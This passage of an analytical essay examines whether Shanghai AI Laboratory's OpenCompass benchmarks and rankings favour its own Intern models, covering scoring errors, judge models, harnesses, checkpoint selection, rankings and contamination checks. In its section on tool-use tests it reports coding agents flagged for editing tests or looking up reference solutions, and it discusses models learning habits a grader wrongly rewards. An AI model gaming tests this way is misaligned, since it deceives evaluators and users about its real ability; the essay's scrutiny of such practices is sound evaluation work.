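A fourth discrepancy affects a rival model's score. On MathVision, another test of mathematics with pictures, the report lists MiMo-VL at 38.1, the score it gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. InternLM's project page lists MiMo-VL at 54.5. Intern-S1-mini scores 51.4, so the report wrongly places it ahead of MiMo-VL.

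These look like copying errors, and the team published the correct figures elsewhere, which someone trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to do. But all four errors favour Intern-S1-mini, and the only difference in the other direction is 0.2 points for MiMo-VL on one test. Four errors are too few to prove a pattern, but they would be consistent with the team rechecking only disappointing numbers.

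## How a score is produced, and where the laboratory's choices enter

Whoever runs a test chooses how to word the questions, how long the answers may be and what counts as correct. These choices can change a score by several points even when everyone acts in good faith. Copying errors can also change a score after it has been measured.

### Settings for the model

The published settings for Intern-S1 are in OpenCompass' *Tutorial for Evaluating Intern-S1*. Those for CompassAcademic, the ranking based on public tests, are in OpenCompass' *Guide to Reproducing CompassAcademic Leaderboard Results*.

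| Setting | Intern-S1 | CompassAcademic |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| top_p | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Longest output, in tokens | 64,000 | 64,000 or 32,000 |
| Judge model | blank, for the user to fill in | CompassVerifier-32B |

Temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one, and top_p stops it from picking very unlikely ones. The difference between temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 is small. The length limit matters more, because it can cut a model off before it answers. The CompassAcademic guide's sample settings for Qwen3-235B, the model that Intern-S1 builds on, allow 32,000 tokens, half of Intern-S1's limit. If the team used these settings for the ranking, Qwen was at a disadvantage on problems that need long reasoning. The effect was probably small, since Qwen's AIME score is slightly higher in the ranking than in the Intern-S1 report.

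The tutorial also differs slightly from the model report. *Intern-S1* lists a limit of 65,536 tokens and restricts each choice to the 50 most likely tokens, a restriction missing from the tutorial.

For Intern-S1-Pro, the team used two groups of settings. With reasoning on, the temperature was 0.8 and the token limit 65,536. With reasoning off, the temperature was 0 and the limit 32,768. *Intern-S1-Pro* specifies which group applied to each benchmark but not why. For example, reasoning was on for SFE but off for MicroVQA, although both consist of questions about scientific images. Trying both groups and publishing the better result would give the model two chances at each benchmark. Nothing in the report suggests that the team did this, but publishing both results would have ruled it out. The report also omits the settings used for competing models.

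The wording of the prompt may matter more for Intern-S1-Pro than for competing models. During training, the team put one kind of instruction before scientific material and another before general text, to keep the two from interfering. The model may therefore do better on a scientific test that opens with the kind of instruction it saw before scientific material. The report does not say which instructions the tests used.

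The toolkit can also change a prompt by accident. In March 2026 OpenCompass announced an option that passes a benchmark's original prompts to the model "without unintended formatting transformations", which implies that such changes had been happening. Intern-S1 and Intern-S1-Pro came out before this option existed.

### Tests that involve tools

A model that has to search the web or repair software works inside a harness, a program that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. *AgentCompass* (2026), the technical paper on the team's toolkit for such tests, shows that the choice of harness can change which of two models scores higher. The team tested seven models, none from its own laboratory, and averaged each score over three runs. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing software in several programming languages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro led Gemini-3.1-Pro by 72.4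 to 44.0 with the Mini-SWE-agent harness but trailed it by 61.8 to 63.0 with OpenHands.

The team's scores also differ from figures published elsewhere. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.7 points lower than its official figure on DeepSearchQA, a web research test, and GLM-5.2 scored 15.0 points higher on SWE-bench Pro, another software test. Where the team found two outside figures, it compared its score with the closer one, so the full differences may be larger.

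The laboratory wrote its own simple harness to score Intern-S1-Pro on GAIA, which also tests web research. A team that develops a model and a harness together can easily end up with a model that suits the harness. Even if that happened here, Kimi-K2.5 still scored higher than Intern-S1-Pro (79.9 against 77.4).

*AgentCompass* also checked successful solutions for suspected cheating, such as editing the tests or looking up the reference solution. On SWE-bench Pro, it flagged 39% of GLM-5.2's successful solutions and 10% of Claude's. The check is useful, but it covered only rival models.

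### Rules and judge models

Whoever runs a test must also decide how to grade the answers. EvalScope, a toolkit from Alibaba's ModelScope team, uses OpenCompass's copy of the 2025 AIME problems but checks the numerical answers with a fixed rule instead of a judge model. EvalScope could therefore mark a correct answer wrong because its format is unexpected, while OpenCompass could still accept it.

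OpenCompass' configuration file for Intern-S1, *eval_bench_intern_s1.py*, applies a cascade evaluator, which combines a rule with a judge model, to AIME 2025 and GPQA. OpenCompass' *LLM as Judge Evaluation* describes two modes. In the sequential mode, the rule checks every answer, and only the answers it rejects go to the judge. In the parallel mode, both check every answer, and an answer counts as correct if either accepts it. The documentation says the parallel mode "can increase the leniency of evaluation".

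Both modes give the same score as long as the judge is consistent. In the documentation's example of the sequential mode, the rule accepts 70 of 100 answers, the judge accepts 15 of the other 30, and the score is 85. In the parallel mode, the judge would also read the 70 answers that the rule accepted, which would take more calls to the judge but leave the score unchanged. Both modes are lenient in the same way, because the judge can accept an answer that the rule rejected but can't reject one that the rule accepted.

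Having a judge recheck only the answers that the rule rejects makes sense if rules mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, but it also accepts some wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 answers right. The rule accepts 720 of the right answers (90%) and no wrong ones, and the judge is correct 90% of the time on the rest. The judge then adds 72 of the 80 right answers that the rule missed, but also 20 of the 200 wrong ones, so the model scores 81.2 instead of 80. A weaker model with 600 right answers would score 63.4, which is 3.4 points too high rather than 1.2.

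A lenient grader tends to help weaker models, whoever built them. It would favour the laboratory's models in particular only if it accepted their wrong answers more readily than rivals'.

### Training a model against its grader

Intern-S1's training gives a reason to worry about this. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For questions with reference answers, the Intern-S1 team used CompassVerifier and a rule-based checker as graders. The model wrote eight answers to each question and learned to imitate the accepted ones, including any wrong ones that CompassVerifier accepted.

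A model trained in this way can learn habits that its grader wrongly rewards. The CompassAcademic guide names CompassVerifier-32B, the largest version, as the ranking's grader. If Intern-S1 learned such habits from CompassVerifier, it would score too high on that ranking without anyone intending it. The Intern-S1-Pro report doesn't identify the grader used in that model's training, so an overlap between the training grader and the ranking's grader is documented only for Intern-S1.

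The size of the problem depends on how often CompassVerifier is wrong. In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the verifier on 2,817 difficult cases. They started with more than 1.3 million answers from 53 models, including InternLM and many of its rivals. They then removed answers on which three Qwen models agreed and those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict under several prompts. People labelled the remaining answers. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human labels.

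| Grader | Mathematics | General reasoning | Knowledge | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 84.1 | 92.1 | 95.1 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 79.4 | 89.9 | 92.8 | 87.9 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 88.4 | 81.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.4 | 81.5 | 80.6 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

On the hard part of VerifyBench, another team's test, CompassVerifier-32B was right 89.7% of the time with its own prompt and 86.8% with VerifyBench's prompt. Both tests consist of hard cases, so its error rate on ordinary answers should be well below 10%.

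The human labellers marked most of the disputed answers as wrong, and Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that judge models tend to accept wrong answers. Reinforcement learning exploits this kind of error. The team tried to limit the damage by training CompassVerifier to label some answers as invalid, such as those that break off or repeat endlessly.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues come close to testing this problem. They trained copies of a small Qwen model with different graders and measured each copy on AIME 2025. The untrained model scored 1.8. Training raised the score to 7.2 with a rule-based grader, 15.4 with Qwen2.5-32B as grader, and 17.2 with CompassVerifier-32B. Most of the improvement over the rule-based grader therefore came from using any capable judge model. The further 1.8 points with CompassVerifier could reflect better mathematics or a better fit to the grader.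 Distinguishing the two would require scoring every copy with several graders, but the paper gives only one score per copy.

CompassAcademic leaves little room for this effect. Of the ranking's six tests, GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple choice, a format in which CompassVerifier-32B was right 96.2% of the time even on the disputed cases. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Simple programs can check whether a response follows IFEval's instructions, and LiveCodeBench runs the code a model writes. That leaves HLE, whose very hard expert questions include short-answer as well as multiple-choice ones, according to *OpenCompass*. The risk is greater on tests whose answers are long formulas, where CompassVerifier-32B's accuracy fell to 79.9%.

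The grader, CompassVerifier, is public, so a rival could train against it too. The laboratory had a head start, though, since Intern-S1 came out in July 2025, a month before the CompassVerifier paper.

### Bias in judge models

A judge can also be biased towards a model that never trained against it. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports a clear bias in judge models towards their "students", meaning models trained on text the judge generated. The bias was stronger for smaller students and certain types of question, and was especially hard to detect in subjective questions.

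This finding applies only loosely to Intern-S1, because CompassVerifier selected the model's training answers rather than writing them. It also checks whether an answer matches a reference, such as the number 70, which leaves less room for stylistic preference than judging which of two essays is better.

CompassVerifier, the judge model, is also related to Intern-S1, because Liu and colleagues built it on Qwen2.5 and Intern-S1 builds on Qwen3. If it scored Qwen-based models too generously, Alibaba's own Qwen models would benefit at least as much as Intern-S1.

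The tests in *AgentCompass* allow a rough check for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of close relatives. GPT-5.5 graded the research tasks in FrontierScience and came fourth of seven, behind GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A small Qwen model graded DeepSearchQA, and the Qwen model on the list came sixth. Any self-preference was too weak to put GPT-5.5 or the listed Qwen model first. However, these tasks have reference answers or marking criteria, so the results are little guide to self-preference when judging style.

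Style counts for much more on CompassBench, the team's own test. Under the August 2024 rules, published in OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍* ("Introduction to CompassBench"), a large language model judges responses to the language, reasoning and instruction-following tasks. It uses a checklist to compare each response with a reference response, then picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The OpenCompass team has built a judge for such comparisons, which it describes in *CompassJudger-1*, but the rules do not name the judge used for the August 2024 ranking. To rule out favouritism, the team could repeat the grading with judges from several companies and publish how much the order changes.

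### Choosing the final version

At the end of reinforcement learning, the Intern-S1 team averaged the parameters of several checkpoints (saved versions of the model) that had done best on "the full evaluation set". This kind of selection makes a model look better than it is, because the best score is usually partly luck. For example, if four checkpoints are equally good and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will on average be about 2 points (1.03 standard deviations) above the true value.

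The effect on Intern-S1 was probably smaller. If the evaluation set resembled the 17 benchmarks in the report's main comparison, and the luck on each was independent, chance would shift the overall average by only about half a point (2 divided by the square root of 17). The best of four checkpoints would then score about half a point too high. Averaging the checkpoints also produced a new model, so the luck in the earlier runs did not carry over as long as the team tested the new model afresh.

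A better fit to the particular questions can carry over, but it would inflate the published scores only if the evaluation set included the published tests. The report does not say whether it did. In one training experiment on a different model, the team tracked results on AIME 2024, while the published table uses AIME 2025.

The team also used benchmarks to choose training data, adding data one subject at a time and adjusting the proportions based on the scores on related benchmarks. Developers commonly tune their models this way, so the rivals' scores probably got a similar boost.

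### Rerunning the scores

The laboratory's best answer to these doubts is that outsiders can check the scores. Anyone with enough hardware can download Intern-S1, start it on their own servers, specify a judge model and run the text tests with one command. Someone who distrusts CompassVerifier can use another judge, and the toolkit has an option to save every verdict with the prompt the judge received.

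This is a serious defence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro are open to much less inspection, because outsiders can reach them only through their companies' online services.

But the larger the model, the fewer people can use this opportunity. At one byte per parameter, Intern-S1-Pro needs about a terabyte of memory just to load, which fills 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each. Running AIME 32 times could then require up to 63 million tokens of output. Many university groups can't afford this, though a rival company can.

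The settings also change. The CompassAcademic configuration is a "real-time" file, and the team updates existing results when it changes. According to OpenCompass' *Supported Dataset List*, its recommended configurations may also change over time. Updating old results keeps the ranking consistent, but anyone reproducing an older score needs the file used at the time. In September 2026 the team restructured its documentation, and by November the old address of the reproduction guide led to the front page of the new documentation. The code's public history should still contain the older settings, but a reader has to know which version produced which score.

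Outsiders have been able to repeat the AgentCompass tests since that toolkit's release, but they still cannot fully repeat CompassBench. The team has published CompassBench's rules and sample questions since July 2024, but the real mathematics and agent questions differ from the samples. Secrecy keeps the real questions out of training data, but the laboratory's own model developers might be able to see them, while rival developers cannot. There is no evidence that the laboratory's developers have looked. An outside body could keep the questions secret from all model developers by holding them and running the test itself.

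## Public rankings and tests by outsiders

Shanghai AI Laboratory's own models rank low or are missing in the CompassRank tables from 2025 and 2026. CompassRank is OpenCompass's public ranking, so it would be the easiest place for the laboratory to use OpenCompass to promote its models.

### The laboratory's models on its own rankings

GPT-4 Turbo came first in the ranking that the laboratory published in January 2024, with 61.8 points out of 100. In *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning*, Liu (2024) reported for the news service Yicai that Zhipu's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's Ernie Bot 4.0 scored just below it. InternLM2 came out the same month, but Liu doesn't mention it. The laboratory said that the ranking did not cover all developers. One of its scientists, Lin Dahua, said that many Chinese chatbots were good only for customer service and chatting.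 This criticizes the laboratory's domestic competitors, but it is not an obvious way to promote a Chinese model.

An archived copy of the full CompassAcademic table from OpenCompass covers 58 models released up to April 2025. Only one is the laboratory's, the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 from July 2024. It ranks 55th on following instructions (IFEval) and 51st on broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro). Most of the models above it are much larger, so a comparison with models of similar size and age is fairer:

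| Model | Release | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 73.01 | 56.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 72.46 | 50.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | June 2024 | 69.32 | 48.86 |
| Llama3.1-8B | July 2024 | 73.38 | 48.00 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | May 2024 | 52.50 | 46.94 |
| InternLM2.5-7B | July 2024 | 57.30 | 45.30 |
| Ministral-8B | October 2024 | 55.08 | 43.72 |

InternLM2.5 is still near the bottom, but it ranks first on one test with 94.79, though only 17 of the models have scores for it. DeepSeek-V3, which is almost 100 times larger, scores 84.67. A small model that does this well on one test and only modestly on the others was probably trained on many similar questions.

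The archived table leaves out InternLM3, which came out in January 2025. The table in *OpenCompass*, from June 2026, lists 52 models, none of them from the laboratory.

OpenCompass's published rules don't explain why Intern-S1 is missing from the June 2026 table. OpenCompass promises to add new models promptly and to remove those that came out six months to a year ago or earlier. But the table still includes GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, both from April 2025, and Intern-S1 is newer than either. Intern-S1-Pro, from February 2026, may have come out too late for the snapshot, which the paper doesn't date. Intern-S1 was out in time, because the table includes GPT-5, which came out after it. There is no technical obstacle either, since OpenCompass has a tutorial on evaluating Intern-S1. The paper gives no reason for the omission, and it is unclear whether Intern-S1 was ever on the ranking before.

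Intern-S1 would probably have ranked in the upper middle of the table. *Intern-S1* reports scores on four of the ranking's six tests, averaging 83.4. On those four tests, 21 of the 52 listed models average higher, most of them released after Intern-S1, and GLM-4.5 ties with it. This estimate leaves out the two hardest tests and relies on the laboratory's own measurements.

The team may have decided that it shouldn't rank its employer's models, or perhaps nobody on the model team asked for a place, or 22nd place didn't seem worth publishing. In each case, the laboratory isn't using this ranking to push its own models up. Leaving out a 22nd-place result because it wasn't impressive would still be a kind of favouritism, though, because rival developers can't count on having their mediocre results left out.

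Future tables may help to tell these explanations apart. On MMLU-Pro, the larger Intern-S2 model scores 89.75 in *Intern-S2-Preview*, slightly above the best score in the June table (89.31). The same report lists higher scores for Gemini-3.1-Pro (91.00) and Claude Opus 4.8 (90.12). If the laboratory's models return to the ranking only once they can place near the top, a policy of not ranking its own models will no longer be a credible explanation.

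Leaving the laboratory's models off CompassAcademic also makes the scores in the Intern reports harder to check. CompassAcademic tests all its models with one published configuration, and without an entry there, readers have only the reports' own tables. The team could list the models with their scores, mark them as the laboratory's own and leave them unranked.

### SenseTime's first place

SenseTime, the laboratory's commercial partner on the first InternLM, announced that its SenseNova-V6.5 Pro had taken first place on OpenCompass's multimodal ranking, which tests models on images as well as text. The model scored 82.2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. SenseTime said the result made SenseNova V6.5 one of the most powerful multimodal models in the world, and it praised OpenCompass's standards as fair, open and reproducible. In the announcement, SenseTime named the laboratory as the ranking's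 publisher but did not mention that the two had built a model together.

The announcement also quotes Lin Dahua as SenseTime's co-founder, executive director and chief scientist. He is very probably the same Lin Dahua who commented on the January 2024 ranking as a scientist at the laboratory. If so, a senior figure at the winning company had also spoken for the institution that runs the ranking, and the announcement should have disclosed that, whether or not it affected the score.

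The University of Hong Kong (HKU) published a ranking of its own in October 2025. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*, tested an older SenseNova, V6, in two versions:

| Model | HKU score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking mode) | 91 |
| GPT-5 (automatic mode) | 85 |
| SenseNova V6 Reasoning | 80 |
| SenseNova V6 Pro | 75 |
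| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75 |

The team's full report, *中文语境下高阶人工智能模型推理能力评测报告* (2025), describes the method. Answering each question requires both the picture and the text. One question shows some people and asks whether they are tall enough for a roller coaster with a 1.5-metre height limit. Twenty-nine graduate students graded the answers in random order, after three practice answers for each new type of question.

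HKU's results agree with OpenCompass's on Gemini, which the better SenseNova version beats by five points, but not on GPT-5, which leads that version by 11 points in thinking mode. SenseTime may have closed the gap with V6.5, and the two rankings use different questions.

HKU's ranking also has oddities that make it a poor standard for judging OpenCompass. Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released as a text-only model, scores 76, one point more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In HKU Business School's earlier image test, *Evaluation of Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts*, SenseTime's model failed to respond to at least five prompts, and HKU warned that this might have lowered its score. So the comparison gives some reason to doubt that SenseNova was really ahead of GPT-5, but no good evidence that OpenCompass favoured SenseTime.

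### The college entrance exam

In June 2024 OpenCompass gave seven models China's college entrance exam, the gaokao, just after students had sat it. The questions were new, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The laboratory's model, InternLM2, came third in the first results, which covered Chinese, mathematics and English. Liu (2024) reported in *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test* that Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 303 out of 420, GPT-4o 296 and InternLM2 295.5. InternLM2 had the best mathematics mark but still failed, with 75 out of 150.

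Lei, Liang and colleagues (2024) report in *GAOKAO-Eval*, the laboratory's paper on the test, that 54 experienced examiners marked the answers without knowing that a machine had written them. This made it hard for the examiners to favour the laboratory's own AI. At least three teachers marked each question, and the team averaged their marks and reviewed large differences.

The choice of entrant is more troubling. Liu's article and Global Times' *AI models get poor score when tackling gaokao questions* (2024) both call it InternLM2, which readers would take to be the laboratory's general-purpose model. Lei and colleagues call it WQX, a specialist model that the laboratory made by training the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 on 17.5 million exam questions and material from academic books. WQX is almost certainly the model in the news reports. Without the 30 points for the English listening section,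 its marks in the paper add up to 294.5, which is one point below the published total because of a one-point difference in mathematics.

Training on past exam questions isn't cheating, and students do it too. But the result is weaker evidence about InternLM2 than the news reports implied, and the laboratory knew how it had trained the model it entered. InternLM (2024) released WQX just before the exam and later advertised it as comparable to GPT-4o and better than a series of open models. Qwen2-72B, also an open model, scored higher than WQX in four of the five totals below. The first column is from Liu's article, and the others are from the paper, which added subjects and a second version of the exam.

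| Model | First results | New Curriculum, science | New Curriculum, arts | Paper A, science | Paper A, arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 303 | 465 | 546 | 488 | 516 |
| GPT-4o | 296 | 467 | 531 | 485.5 | 501.5 |
| WQX | 295.5 | 468.5 | 531.5 | 462 | 463 |

WQX came first only in the New Curriculum science total, where it led by 1.5 points. That lead is too small to mean much, because Lei and colleagues found that the teachers' marks were unusually inconsistent in more than 32% of cases. The laboratory had acknowledged possible marking errors when it announced the first results, according to the Chinese newspaper report *7个AI“参加”语数外高考* (2024) ("Seven AIs 'sit' the gaokao in Chinese, maths and English").

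According to the same newspaper report, the laboratory left out closed commercial models because it couldn't tell when their developers had last updated them, and included GPT-4o only as a reference. The reason is sound, since a company could have updated its model after the exam. The rule also meant that WQX didn't compete with most of the strongest commercial models.

In at least one case, the team ran extra tests that raised a rival's low score. Qwen's New Curriculum science total was only 404 when it included answers from Alibaba's separate image model, which did badly on questions with pictures. The team therefore also ran the text-only Qwen2-72B on physics, chemistry and geography, which raised the total to 465, almost level with WQX.

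### Contamination and other checks on the models

*ConStat* (2024), a contamination study from outside the laboratory, looks for models that do better on a well-known benchmark than their results on comparable questions would predict. It includes four InternLM2 models and finds very little evidence of contamination overall. None of the four seems to have memorised particular test questions. However, two do much better on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, than on similar problems. These are the general 7-billion-parameter model and a mathematics version of the same size, with estimated effects of 20% and 40%. Contamination may not be the cause, because models this small can't solve such problems in one go and their developers had trained them to work step by step.

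The laboratory's own GSM8K check, in the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), points the same way. A lower number means that the model finds the text more familiar:

| Model | Test questions | Imitations of them | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Base | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.75 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1.48 | 1.46 | 1.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 1.33 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| Llama2-7B | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.50 |

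InternLM2-7B predicts the text of the real GSM8K test questions no better than it predicts GPT-4's imitations, so it probably wasn't trained on them. It predicts the training questions, which GSM8K's makers publish for models to train on, much better. The base version doesn't, so the difference must come from later training. Qwen-7B shows the same pattern more strongly. Training on these questions is allowed, but it makes a high GSM8K score weaker evidence of general mathematical ability. The laboratory itself published the figures that show this pattern in its model, and ConStat's results agree with them.

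Writing fresh questions is a more direct check. For *GSM1k*, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports drops in accuracy of up to 8% for some models and little or no drop for the leading ones. Similar fresh questions on molecules and materials would be valuable for the Intern-S models, whose largest leads are in those fields. Outsiders can't easily look for test questions in the training data instead. In its entry *Intern-S1*, the European Open Source AI Index found no information on the sources of Intern-S1-Pro's data. (The entry also dates the model to March 2024, almost two years too early, so the index isn't a very careful source.)

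Intern-S1 does less well on a science test that asks models to reason about experiments. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) divides its multiple-choice questions into four kinds:

| Model | Signal perception | Attribute understanding | Comparative reasoning | Causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern-S1 | 39.29 | 21.88 | 28.57 | 37.50 |
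| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.14 | 26.56 | 32.00 | 41.67 |
| GPT-5 | 53.57 | 32.81 | 37.71 | 37.50 |

These percentages are consistent with 291 questions, of which Intern-S1 answered 84 correctly, Qwen3-VL-235B 92 and GPT-5 111. The gap between Intern-S1 and Qwen could easily be due to chance, but the gap between Intern-S1 and GPT-5 probably isn't. The test may well come from the laboratory itself. If so, it is an example of the laboratory publishing poor results for its own model, not an outside check. Either way, Intern-S1 leads on most of the scientific tests in its own report but not on this one.

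### Other evaluators

Fudan University researchers run a ranking called LLMEval, which draws 1,000 questions for each model from a private bank of 220,000. Their paper *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) argues that fixed public tests are vulnerable to contamination and to developers who tune their models for leaderboards. This criticism applies to CompassAcademic, which consists of public tests, although OpenCompass replaces tests once most models do well on them.

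None of the top 20 models on LLMEval's leaderboard is from the laboratory. Qwen3-235B is sixth. GPT-5 is eleventh, behind eight Chinese models and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though an OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, does the grading. On OpenCompass's CompassAcademic, GPT-5 is third and the best version of Qwen3-235B is only 17th. The tests and model settings differ, but OpenCompass clearly doesn't rank Chinese models more favorably than LLMEval does. Fudan, which runs LLMEval, isn't fully independent of the laboratory, since it collaborated on the first InternLM.

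Other developers also run rankings. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), which built the Aquila language models, runs the evaluation platform FlagEval. According to a list of rankings mirrored under the title *Open Agent Leaderboard*, BAAI has a leaderboard for open Chinese models that runs on FlagEval, and Tencent, which makes video generation models, has one for video generation. The laboratory's conflict of interest is therefore not unique, and a rule on how developers list their own models would be useful beyond OpenCompass.
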